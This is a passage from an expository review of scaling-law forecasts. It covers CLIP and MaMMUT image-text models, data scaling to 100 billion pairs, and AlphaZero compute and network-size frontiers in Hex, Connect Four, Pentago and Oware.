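Nezhurina and colleagues mainly wanted to choose between two training methods, CLIP and MaMMUT. Both learn to match images with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the caption, one word fragment at a time. Small models did better with CLIP, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10^10 and 10^11 GFLOPs of training compute on three datasets, in both classification and retrieval.

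The researchers checked the curves by fitting them to runs below 2.5 × 10^11 GFLOPs and predicting the results of larger runs. They tried a saturating power law and a version without a floor. Runs in the table lasted 3.1 billion samples unless marked otherwise.

| Held-out run | Measured accuracy | Predicted with a floor | Predicted without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
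| CLIP L/14 | 76.6% | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP H/14 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| MaMMUT L/14, 1.3 billion samples | 74.9% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 79.4% | 79.7% | 82.5% |

For CLIP, the root-mean-square error was 1.3 points with a floor and 1.6 without one. For MaMMUT, it was 0.8 with a floor and 2.0 without. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two H/14 models, which used about five times the cut-off compute. The two formulas were about equally accurate for the L/16 and L/14 models, which were nearer the cut-off. Similarly, the straight line for Zhai and colleagues' vision transformers failed only far from the fitted runs. Cherti and colleagues used essentially the same formula as the one without a floor. Its predictions were too high in every row, as theirs were for g/14 and G/14.

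The paper's 95% confidence intervals for its predictions were too narrow. Even with the better formula, four of the six results fell outside them. When the formula had no floor, the interval for MaMMUT H/14 ran from 82.2% to 82.8%, about three points above the result. The intervals don't include uncertainty about which formula to use. That choice also mattered for Videau and colleagues' floors.

Nezhurina and colleagues then used all their runs to forecast the performance of L/14 models trained on DataComp for 12.8 billion samples, at just under twice the compute of their largest runs. For CLIP they predicted 79.6%. Another team had already trained that model and reported 79.2%, so this comparison was retrospective. For MaMMUT they predicted 82.0%, then trained the model themselves and got 80.3%. The best MaMMUT model in the fit had scored 79.4%, so the new model achieved about a third of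 the predicted gain.

They attribute the miss to repetition, because 12.8 billion samples meant about nine passes through 1.4 billion pairs and the forecast assumed nearly fresh data. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the CLIP model made the same number of passes and its forecast was off by only 0.4 points. Either repetition hurt MaMMUT more than CLIP, or the MaMMUT curve was too steep to begin with. The held-out results somewhat support the second possibility, since the curve predicted a gain of 2.4 points from L/14 to H/14 and the actual gain was 1.0.

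The predicted ranking of the two methods held up better than the forecast of either one's performance. MaMMUT beat CLIP at L/14, but by 1.1 points instead of the predicted 2.4. The ranking is less certain at larger scales. In the main fits, the floor was 11.1% for CLIP and 7.6% for MaMMUT, so MaMMUT would stay ahead at every larger scale. The researchers repeated the study with a constant learning rate, which saves 98% of the compute because a single run provides results for every training length. They report the same trend, which is correct within the range they measured, but their published fits have floors of 12.1% for CLIP and 19.8% for MaMMUT. Extended to a few times the compute of the 12.8-billion-sample models, those curves cross again and CLIP takes the lead. Lourie and colleagues described this problem, in which a comparison far outside the fitted range depends on the floors.

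### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

If repetition holds back long runs, the obvious remedy is more data. Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest dataset reported before, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained models of the same size on each for 100 billion samples, so the runs differed only in how often they repeated the data. The models were SigLIPs, which are like CLIP but score each image-caption pair separately. These are the error rates for H/14:

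| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 64.9% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Dollar Street, locating a household photograph | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE, naming the country | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

On ImageNet and COCO, most of the benefit came from the first tenfold increase in training data, from 1 to 10 billion image-text pairs. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 10 and 100 billion pairs across their standard benchmarks. However, models kept getting better at identifying where a photograph was taken. On Dollar Street, which shows homes and belongings from many countries and income levels, the second increase helped as much as the first. Performance also improved on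 low-resource languages such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web, so only an enormous sample contains much of it.

The plateau on ImageNet reflects which images are common online more than the limits of the model. A random sample of 10 billion pairs already contains plenty of dogs and cars, and another 90 billion mostly add more of the same. Rare objects and places are still scarce in a sample of 10 billion. Wang and colleagues found that filtering for quality, which usually raises ImageNet scores, made the data less culturally diverse.

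They also fitted saturating power laws to each dataset. The estimated floor for ImageNet error was 26.7% with 1 billion pairs, 24.5% with 10 billion and 23.3% with 100 billion. OpenCLIP's H/14, a model of similar size, had already reached 22.0% after a third as many samples, drawn from 2.3 billion filtered pairs, which is below all three floors. Like the 24% floor that Zhai and colleagues found on ImageNet-21k, these floors depend on the training data and recipe as much as on the test.

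### Questions that larger models still get wrong

Later image-text systems attach an image network to a large language model, so that a user can ask questions about a picture. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, studied how their accuracy depends on scale at the time of use, without training anything. They tested 26 models from two families, InternVL and QwenVL, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about detailed images. Their formula is

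L = e_∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where L is the share of wrong answers, N is the size of the language model, R is the number of pieces of visual input it receives, and e_∞ is the floor. N ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and R grew with the size of the image.

The formula's fit to 650 combinations of model, test and image size explained about 90% of the variation in error. It was typically off by about 4 percentage points, while the OpenCLIP forecasts were off by only one or two.

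Zhao and colleagues then averaged accuracy on each question across all the model and image sizes in each of five model series. In 31% of these question-series pairs, average accuracy was below 20%, and the probability that the models gave to the right answer rose by only 0.014 from the lowest quarter of compute to the highest. In another 49%, average accuracy was between 20% and 90%, and that probability rose by 0.239. The remaining 20% were easy at every scale.

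Random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options would be right 25% of the time, so models that average below 20% tend to prefer a particular wrong answer. The models may share a misunderstanding, or the answer key may be wrong, as it often is for ImageNet.

The fitted floors mostly don't reflect this group. When Zhao and colleagues fitted the formula separately to perception and reasoning questions, the floor was close to zero in 72% of the perception fits and 53% of the reasoning fits. Taken literally, those fits predict that a large enough model would answer everything correctly. Improvement on other questions kept the average error falling, which hid the questions that weren't improving. Sorting questions by skill and setting revealed some of them. Reasoning about scenes in aerial photographs had a fitted floor of 78%, while most groups of questions about reading text or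 identifying objects had a floor near zero.

The fits also show why a wide fitted range matters. QwenVL gives the language model more visual input as images get larger. That input grew by a factor of 34 to 88 over the sizes tested, and Zhao and colleagues could estimate β for every QwenVL group. InternVL cuts images into a limited number of tiles, so its visual input typically changed by a factor of only 1.2. For 9 of its 12 groups, the estimate of β reached the upper limit they had set.

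The formula was better for choosing between models than for finding their limits. The researchers left one model size and one image size out of each fit, then used the formula to pick the best of the omitted combinations under a fixed compute budget. On average, its choice was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the best option. Simple rules, such as always taking the largest language model the budget allowed, chose models that were 4 to 8 points less accurate than the best.

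## Hex, from small boards to larger ones

In the image studies, researchers enlarged the model, the data or the training run but kept the test the same. Jones also enlarged the task, by training agents to play the board game Hex on seven board sizes. Jones wanted to know whether results on small boards predict how much compute an agent needs on a larger one.

### The game and the training loop

Two players play Hex on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. They take turns placing a piece on an empty cell, and each tries to join two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. A game cannot end in a draw, because on a full board one player always has a chain. The classic board is 11×11, but the rules work at any size. The International Computer Games Association's *Hex Information* page lists 10×10, 14×14 and 19×19 as other popular sizes. John Nash proved, without showing how, that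 the first player can always win.

Jones chose Hex for two reasons. The board can be enlarged without changing anything else about the game, whereas chess has no natural larger version. Hex also has so few rules that a graphics card can simulate huge numbers of games at once.

The agents learned with AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind introduced in 2017 and used to reach superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero uses no human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training then repeats a loop:

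1. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions.
2. It converts the number of times the search tried each move into new move probabilities, and chooses its move from them.
3. When the game ends, the program trains the network to predict the search's probabilities and the winner.
4. The improved network plays the next games against itself.

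*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) gives the formula for the second step. The probability of playing move a is N(a)^(1/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all moves, where N(a) is the number of times the search tried move a and T controls how random the play is. Suppose a search tried three moves 40, 16 and 8 times. With T = 1 their probabilities are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and with T = 0.5 they are about 83%, 13% and 3%. Because the search looks ahead, its probabilities are usually better than the network's own. The network is then trained to match them, and the next search starts from a better network.

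### Two hundred agents on seven boards

Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. Most other settings stayed the same, including a search of 64 positions per move. Jones saved each agent at intervals during training, for a total of 2,800 snapshots. The snapshots played one another in matches of 1,024 games, with each side moving first in half of them, and Jones used the results to calculate an Elo rating for every snapshot. All the training took about 500 hours on RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

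When people play Hex, the second player can usually swap sides after the opening move, which offsets the first player's advantage. Jones left out this rule and had agents play each other twice, with each going first once. Two perfect players would each win one game, so each should score 50%.

Jones used MoHex, an older Hex program, as the perfect opponent and stopped at 9×9 because that was the largest board on which it could play perfectly. The best agents on each board scored about 50% against MoHex over 128 games, and Jones set their level as zero on the rating scale. Chance could shift a score over that many games by about 7 percentage points, or 50 Elo points. This uncertainty is minor, since 50 points correspond to about 25% more compute on the fitted curve.

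Zero also may not quite mean perfect play. *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero* (Daliri, 2022) describes MoHex's solver as perfect on 6×6 boards but able to solve 8×8 boards only "near-perfectly". Daliri also warns that AlphaZero agents practise mostly against good moves and may answer a bad one wrongly. An agent could therefore match MoHex and still lose games that a perfect player would win.

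### A frontier with five constants

The compute frontier has the same shape on every board. Ratings start flat at the level of random play, then climb steadily with the logarithm of compute and flatten again at perfect play. Jones fitted this shape to all seven boards at once. With n for the length of the board's side and C for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the formula is

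plateau = −270n + 570,

incline = 510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400.

The predicted Elo equals the incline, except that it cannot fall below the plateau or rise above zero. With 10^16 operations on a 9×9 board, for example, the incline is 8,160 − 3,870 − 4,400 = −110. An agent with that rating should win about 35% of its games against a perfect player. On an 8×8 board, the same compute gives an incline of +320, so the predicted Elo is zero.

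The formula has five fitted constants. Unlike the floors in the ImageNet curves, the ceiling is not one of them.

Along the incline, performance rises by about 510 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Adding a row and a column to the board lowers the incline by 430 points. Each step up in board size therefore multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven.

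Jones also reports that with each added row, the compute needed to begin beating random play rises fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 Elo points. The published constants instead give about twofold and 270 points. The fourfold and 500-point figures cannot both be right. If the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold per row while the compute needed to begin beating random play rises only fourfold, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 7/4. At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, that widens the gap by only about 120 points. Widening by 500 points per row would also put random play on a 9×9 board below −3,000, while the plotted ratings go down to about −2,000. The published constants are therefore probably closer to the data.

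The table compares the limits set for each board with the compute that the formula gives for perfect play.

| Board | Largest network | Compute limit per run | Compute for perfect play, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 layers of 2 neurons | 10^12 | 10^11.2 |
| 4×4 | 4 layers of 16 | 10^13 | 10^12.0 |
| 5×5 | 8 layers of 16 | 10^13.5 | 10^12.8 |
| 6×6 | 8 layers of 128 | 10^14.6 | 10^13.7 |
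| 7×7 | 8 layers of 512 | 10^16 | 10^14.5 |
| 8×8 | 8 layers of 512 | 10^16.5 | 10^15.4 |
| 9×9 | 8 layers of 1,024 | 10^17 | 10^16.2 |

### Twice the compute, two wins in three

Jones points out that the slope resembles that of a simple game, an observation credited to the researcher Paul Christiano. In this game, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time.

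In general, a player who draws n numbers against an opponent's m has n to m odds of winning. The Elo difference is then 400 log₁₀(n/m), or 400 points for a tenfold advantage. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that this holds for any continuous distribution, because only the order of the numbers matters.

The slope measured in Hex is somewhat steeper, at 510 points per tenfold increase in compute rather than 400. At that slope, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins 71% of games instead of 67%, and one with ten times as much has odds of 19 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The difference is small for a doubling but grows over larger increases in compute. By the formula, random play on a 9×9 board is 1,860 points below perfect play, and closing that gap would take ten times as much compute at 400 points per tenfold as at 510.

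Jones speculates that Hex might reduce to each agent having a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, with the better strategy winning, but treats the match as a coincidence until other games show the same thing. The steeper slope in Hex suggests that this account is incomplete, since the random draws are independent, whereas each AlphaZero game helps to train the network that plays the next. In their study of language-model agents, Liu and colleagues likewise treat a slope steeper than the 400-point line as a sign that an agent is doing better than repeated fresh attempts. The random-draw game also has no board, so it doesn't explain why perfect play takes seven times as much compute with each added row.

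### Predicting boards left out of the fit

To test whether small boards predict larger ones, Jones refitted the formula to the boards up to a given size and compared its predictions with the frontiers on the larger, held-out boards.

The smallest fit used only the 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Jones reports that it already predicted results on larger boards fairly well, and that the error fell exponentially with each board added to the fit. Two board sizes can set a trend, but checking whether it is straight takes at least three. The study does not say how many boards are enough.

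Jones plots the error as residual variance, on an axis marked from 0.3 down to 0.003. This is presumably the share of the variation in ratings that the curve doesn't explain. If ratings on a 9×9 board were spread evenly between random and perfect play, residual variances of 0.3, 0.03 and 0.003 would mean typical errors of about 290, 90 and 30 Elo points. On the incline, those errors equal misjudging the compute by factors of 3.8, 1.5 and 1.15. An error of 90 points would be small enough to plan a training run, but an error of 290 would leave the budget very uncertain.

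Some of the plotted errors come from fits that had already used the frontiers they are scored against, because the axis extends to the fit on all seven boards. For 9×9, only the fits that stop at 8×8 or earlier give forecasts.

Even so, the formula extrapolates impressively far. It predicts that perfect play on a 9×9 board takes about 16,000 times as much compute as on a 4×4 board. The image benchmark whose results favoured broken power laws tested extrapolation only up to a doubling.

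The test is less independent than it looks, because Jones tried several formulas before choosing this one and had the results for every board by then. A linear dependence on board size was a natural guess, but someone with results only up to 5×5 might have chosen a different curve. The limits on network size and run length also came from preliminary experiments on each board, which a forecaster would not have for a new size. These limits probably did little harm, since every compute limit was 4 to 30 times what the formula requires for perfect play.

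Hex may also be unusually easy to forecast. Jones found no jump in performance on boards up to 9×9, although he had wondered whether one would appear at some board size or level of compute, perhaps because a network had learned a key idea. He cautioned that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Neumann and Gros found similar power laws in Connect Four and Pentago, but later found that the largest networks played worse in Checkers and Oware.

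### Projections for 11×11 and 13×13

Jones did not publish forecasts for boards above 9×9. The ones below come from putting larger values of n into the fitted formula and finding where the incline reaches zero, which is at

log₁₀ C = (4,400 + 430n) / 510.

For 11×11 this is 9,130/510, or 17.9. An appendix to Jones's paper gives an alternative fit, with a slope of 600, a board-size coefficient of −590 and a constant of −4,700. The table also includes projections from this fit. The times assume that training runs as fast as on 9×9, where an agent came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in a little under three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti.

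| Board | Compute for perfect play, main fit | Time on one card, main fit | Compute for perfect play, alternative fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 10^16.2 | 3 hours | 10^16.7 |
| 10×10 | 10^17.1 | 21 hours | 10^17.7 |
| 11×11 | 10^17.9 | 6 days | 10^18.7 |
| 13×13 | 10^19.6 | 10 months | 10^20.6 |

Each extra row requires 7 times as much compute under the main fit and nearly 10 times as much under the alternative. The two fits differ by a factor of 3 on 9×9, where there are data, and by a factor of more than 10 on 13×13. Even a forecast based on seven boards is therefore uncertain by about an order of magnitude when extended four rows.

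The formula also predicts that a budget of 10^16 operations, which gives a rating of −110 on 9×9, would give −970 on 11×11, or roughly one win in 270 games against a perfect player.

Several things could make the real cost higher than the main fit suggests. The actual frontiers are S-shaped and round off near the top, while the formula has a sharp corner, so the last few points before perfect play cost more than the straight incline implies. The fixed search of 64 positions could also become a handicap. A 7×7 board has 49 cells, so 64 positions are enough to try every opening move. A 9×9 board has 81 cells and a 13×13 board has 169, so the search has to rely more and more on the network to decide which moves deserve attention. A larger search would make each training game more expensive. (Searching harder only during play would also help, since Jones found that ten times the training compute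 could replace about 15 times the compute for search.)

Jones's figures come from one implementation of AlphaZero, trained separately on each board size. A better method might need much less compute, and so might an agent that learned on a small board before moving to a larger one.

### Later agents on larger boards

Programs have played Hex on boards much larger than 9×9, but none of their results tests the projection. *Polygames* (Cazenave, Chen and colleagues, 2020) described an AlphaZero-style system whose networks work on boards of any size. The system beat strong human players on 19×19, which many people had thought too large for this kind of learning. These wins show that good play on large boards is possible, but they don't measure how far the system was from perfect play. Jones could not find training times for it even on 9×9.

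*Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) comes closer to a proper test, because it tracked two learning methods, descent and Polygames, on 11×11 for 30 days. About every two days, each program played 600 games against MoHex 2.0, a former computer champion. Descent did much better, although Polygames had evaluated three times as many positions. The compute needed on 11×11 therefore depends heavily on the learning method, and a formula fitted to one AlphaZero program may not suit another. The experiment also lacked a perfect opponent and the range of network sizes needed to build a frontier.

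In *From Images to Connections*, Keller, Blüml and colleagues (2023) trained three networks on 11×11 boards for 110 hours each, then had them play one another on boards from 8×8 to 15×15. These matches rank the networks on each board but give no common scale across boards. The paper's puzzles, on boards from 8×8 to 25×25, are more relevant to the forecast. In each puzzle, the right move in one corner depends on a piece in a distant corner. The two convolutional networks, which process a board mainly through small neighbourhoods, made far more mistakes than a network that represents the board as a graph of connections. One of them failed even on 11×11, its training size. These distant connections get longer as the board grows, so a trend that was smooth up to 9×9 could still worsen for some network designs.

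The most heavily trained of these programs is KataHex, which its developer adapted from KataGo, an open-source AlphaZero-style program for Go. According to the project page, *KataHex 2024*, training took about six months on an RTX 4090 graphics card, including four months on 15×15. (The developer's project list, *KataGomo*, lists the total as 150 days.) The formula gives 10^21.3 operations for perfect play on 15×15, or nearly 40 years on an RTX 2080 Ti. The RTX 4090 is several times faster, but by this formula KataHex should still be hundreds of Elo points short of perfect play. However, its training method is different, and there is no perfect player on 15×15 to measure it against.

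KataHex's developer estimates that the compute for one game of self-play on an n×n board grows as n^4, because both the work per move and the number of moves grow with the board's area. With the extra search that large boards tend to need, the growth can reach n^7. Going from 9×9 to 13×13 would then multiply the compute per game by about 4 at the lower rate and 13 at the higher one. Jones's formula multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 2,400 over the same range, so most of the increase would have to come from larger networks and many more games.

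Agents can also carry over much of their skill from a smaller board to a larger one. In the KataHex developer's experience, a network plays well on boards up to about 1.5 times as wide as the largest it has trained on. A network trained on boards up to 15×15 played well on 19×19 but not on 27×27, and a short period of training on 19×19 was enough for it to play well on 27×27 too. By this rule of thumb, a network trained on 9×9 could play reasonably on 13×13 with far less compute than perfect play there is projected to need. Jones's formula does not cover such an agent, because it describes agents tested on the same size of board they trained on.

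Experiments on 11×11 boards now need little enough computing for a hobbyist to run them. *Hexbot Part 4* (2026) describes a May 2026 hobby project in which the developer trained an AlphaZero-style agent for 24 hours and saved 142 versions along the way. The developer estimated how many random playouts a plain tree search would need to match each version's choice of moves. The latest versions outperformed the strongest search that was practical to test, which used 100 million playouts. A network about one-sixth the size, trained on the same games, played equally well and about ten times faster. The developer did not test the agent against MoHex or KataHex.

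### What a test would take

Nobody appears to have repeated Jones's experiment on a board larger than 9×9, so the forecast is untested. The obstacle is the lack of a perfect opponent on larger boards. Computer searches have identified every winning opening move on boards up to 9×9, but only four on 10×10. Compute is no longer a barrier, since the main fit predicts that a single graphics card from 2018 could train a perfect 10×10 player within a day.

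KataHex does not fill the gap. Its developer used it to study a version of Hex with a move limit, and described the results in *Analysis of the length of optimal games of Hex game*. On boards up to 9×9, the program predicted with near certainty whether the first player could win within a given limit. From 10×10 onwards its predictions were often less certain, and the developer offers those results only as estimates.

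Much of the formula can be tested without a perfect opponent, by playing agents against each other and against a player that moves at random. On an 11×11 board, such matches could check whether agents begin to beat random play at about 10^13.2 operations and then gain 510 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, as the formula implies. A run of 10^16 operations would take about two hours on an RTX 2080 Ti and should produce an agent about 1,400 points above random play.

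Only the top of the curve requires knowledge of perfect play, and Daliri's thesis offers a partial substitute for that knowledge. It scores agents by how often they choose a winning move in positions that MoHex has solved, which took about a twentieth of the time of playing full matches. On 11×11, a solver could probably handle many late-game positions, when few cells are empty, but this would not test an agent's opening moves.

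## Connect Four, Pentago and games where larger networks played worse

Jones's formula for Hex gives the compute an agent needs but not how large its network should be. A larger network uses more compute per move, so it plays fewer training games with a fixed amount of compute. In 2022, Neumann and Gros looked for the best balance between network size and number of training games by training AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago.

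In Connect Four, players drop discs into a seven-column grid, and the first to line up four wins. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles on a 6×6 board, rotating one quarter of the board after each placement. A player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four but can have 288 in Pentago.

The networks were small stacks of fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Neumann and Gros varied only the width, from 4 to 256 neurons per layer. Counting the connections gives roughly 600 to 230,000 parameters for Connect Four. They trained each size six times, for 10,000 steps with 300 search steps per move, and left nearly all other settings at the software's defaults.

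### A power law in strength

Elo ratings are based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player of strength γ_i has an expected score of γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j) against a player of strength γ_j. Ratings are logarithmic in strength, so if strength follows a power law in the number of network parameters N, γ = kN^α, a plot of rating against log₁₀ N is a straight line with slope 400α. The constant k cancels when two such agents play each other, so the expected score depends only on the ratio of their sizes.

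Neumann and Gros found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago followed power laws in network size and compute until agents came close to perfect play. They measured the size exponent on fully trained agents and the compute exponent on the agents that played best for each amount of training compute. An appendix adds Oware, a game in which players move seeds around 12 pits and capture them.

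| Game | Size exponent | Compute exponent | Exponent of best size against compute | Elo gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 220 |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 220 |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 148 |

In Connect Four, an agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should score 65%, and one with twice the training compute should score 59%. The slope in Hex corresponds to a compute exponent of about 1.3, more than twice the one for Connect Four. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but noted that Jones varied the networks' depth as well as their width.

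The exponents also depend on how long the agents train. In a shorter paper from the same year, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Neumann and Gros (2022) stopped training after 2,000 steps, which they believed was long enough for the largest networks to converge. The size exponents were 0.35 for Connect Four, 0.65 for Pentago and 0.45 for Oware. All three were higher in the longer runs, although for Connect Four a change in how long agents chose their moves partly at random may have contributed. The Connect Four and Pentago exponents were close in the longer runs, which led Neumann and Gros to suggest that a class of games might share the same exponents. The match may be a coincidence of the settings, since the two exponents differed by almost a factor of two in the shorter runs.

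### The best network size for a given budget

The exponent for the best size follows from the other two. For fully trained agents in Connect Four, strength is proportional to N^0.88. For agents of the best size at each budget, it is proportional to C^0.55, where C is the training compute. If both hold for the best size, N_opt, then

N_opt^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N_opt ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.625.

With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times larger and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions.

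The derivation combines laws for two different groups of agents. The size law describes agents that have finished improving, but agents on the compute frontier stopped training long before that point. This works only if frontier agents fall short of their full strength by the same factor at every size. The data support this assumption, because when Neumann and Gros fitted only the line's height, the predicted slope matched the sizes of the frontier agents.

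That checked consistency within one set of runs. They did not use the line to choose a larger network and then train it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists the work among earlier studies that did not validate their predictions.

### Were AlphaZero's networks too small?

Neumann and Gros extended the line to the compute that DeepMind used to train AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Both networks were far smaller than the law's optimal size for that compute. If the law applied to them, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of training compute.

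This extrapolation is so long that small differences in the exponent matter. AlphaZero's networks had 27.6 million parameters, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). A network 100 times larger would have about 2.8 billion, 12,000 times as many as the largest Connect Four network in the fit. For every millionfold increase in compute, the best network size grows six times as much with an exponent of 0.62 as with Oware's exponent of 0.49. Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero's networks still looked too small with the Oware exponent, but by much less.

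They also warned that chess and Go are much larger games and that AlphaZero used convolutional networks. They supported the extrapolation by noting that the published training curves for both DeepMind programs have long, nearly flat tails. Under their law, the best use of a compute budget is to train a larger network and stop well before the curve flattens.

Another objection is that large networks are slow to use. Neumann and Gros tested this by giving all their Connect Four agents the same compute per move, so larger networks searched fewer positions. Ratings rose with size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. A program playing against the clock faces the same trade-off between network size and search, so DeepMind could have had good reason to choose smaller networks than the training law implies.

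### What later chess and Go networks show

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that began as a re-creation of AlphaZero, now uses larger networks than AlphaZero did. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined a Leela network with 109 million parameters, about four times as many as AlphaZero had. The largest model in the Leela project's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) has about 240 million. The project's download page, *Best Networks*, generally recommends the largest network a user's hardware can run.

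All this suggests that networks larger than AlphaZero's are useful in chess, but not that AlphaZero's were too small for their training compute. Leela's networks also have a different design. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that its best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than its best convolutional network when both played without search, despite having fewer parameters and needing less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transformer design added more than 100 Elo points to the full program. Its networks trained on games that the engine had already played, so their training compute doesn't include the compute used to generate those games. Generating games took most of AlphaZero's total compute.

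The record for Go is just as mixed. The open-source Go program KataGo was using a 60-block network to generate games in 2022, according to its training log. The following year, an 18-block network of a new design was about as strong and ran faster. A slower 28-block network followed in 2024 and was stronger even with equal thinking time. In 2026 the project added a 40-block network and then switched to transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The number of blocks is a poor guide to size. In *KataGo V1.3*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, described a 30-block and a 40-block network as very similar, although the 30-block one had more parameters.

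According to KataGo's log, doubling a network's speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 Elo points. In Connect Four, doubling the number of parameters gained about 106 points with the same number of search steps. If doubling the parameters gained as much in Go but halved the network's speed, the larger network would lose more from the slowdown than it gained from its size. Nobody has shown that the gain in Go is the same, but the comparison illustrates how a network too small for its training budget could still be the better choice for timed games.

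*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small self-play project whose method was closer to AlphaZero's. Its network of 6.3 million parameters reached a rating of 3,251 after two and a half days on eight graphics cards, using 100,000 searches per move. A larger version only matched it in the training time available. This is compatible with the scaling law, which predicts that small networks are best for small training budgets, but it doesn't test which size would be best at AlphaZero's budget.

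None of these projects ran a clean test, which would mean training AlphaZero's own design at several sizes on chess or Go, with the same training compute for each, and comparing the networks at equal search and at equal thinking time. Their results make it plausible that a somewhat larger network would have helped AlphaZero, but they don't support making it 100 times larger.

### From common positions to a power law

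In a 2024 follow-up, Neumann and Gros asked why playing strength follows a power law. They drew on Michaud and colleagues' 2023 explanation for language models, which starts from Zipf's law. In a long text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. More generally, the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n^a, where a is often close to 1 for words.

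Branching can produce the same pattern in board games. Suppose players choose at random among seven moves every turn, and each sequence of moves leads to a different position. After one move there are 7 positions, each occurring in 1/7 of games. After two moves there are 49, each in 1/49 of games, and after three there are 343, each in 1/343. If we sort all positions by frequency, those after two moves take ranks 8 to 56 and those after three take ranks 57 to 399, so frequency falls in steps roughly as 1/n. The rules of real games and the preferences of skilled players smooth out the steps. When Neumann and Gros counted positions in their agents' Connect Four and Pentago games, a was between about 0.8 and 1.0.

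Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often, and that each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters therefore learns the N/c most common skills. Its remaining error is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it has not learned. If a is greater than 1, that total shrinks as N^(1−a), which is a power law. With a = 1.5, a network ten times larger would have about a third of the remaining error.

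In Connect Four, the agents predicted the winner most accurately in the most common positions and steadily less accurately in rarer ones. This is not because common positions are easier to solve, since they mostly occur early in the game, and a program that solves positions exactly takes far longer on them than on later ones.

This account fits an earlier result from 2022, when Neumann and Gros tested Connect Four agents on positions from random games. Larger networks were hardly better at predicting the winner, even though their Elo ratings were much higher. They were clearly better on positions from the agents' own games. A forecast of playing strength based on loss on the random positions would have missed most of the improvement.

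Neumann and Gros looked for a causal link by varying the randomness of trained agents' move choices in matches. Less randomness made some games recur more often and changed the frequency curve. The size exponent changed along with the curve, even though, within the range they used, agents chose a winning move (or a drawing one when no win was available) just as often. They concluded that the distribution of positions affects the scaling law. However, they changed only the matches, not the training, so the experiment does not show that Zipf's law in the training games produced the power law.

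A bigger difficulty is that the explanation gets the order of learning right but cannot yet predict an exponent. The predicted size exponent for loss is a − 1, which is zero or negative for values of a between 0.8 and 1.0, so the formula, taken literally, gives no improvement with size. Neumann and Gros treat board positions only as a stand-in for skills, whose frequencies nobody knows how to measure, and they acknowledge that no complete theory connects the distribution of positions to Elo.

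### Where the largest networks got worse

In Checkers and Oware, ratings rose with network size as usual, then fell. Neumann and Gros plot the decline but do not state how many Elo points the largest networks lost. In 2022 they had described the largest Oware networks as significantly weaker than smaller ones.

A larger network of this type can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the larger networks' weaker play must come from a failure in training. The agents had not reached perfect play either, because Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

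Neumann and Gros attribute the larger networks' worse play to the way Checkers and Oware end. In both games, captures empty the board, so many games pass through the same few endings. Checkers, for instance, has only 992 possible positions with two kings. In Oware, the 100 or so most common positions are all openings, but soon after that rank more than 80% are from the end of the game. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and late positions rarely repeat.

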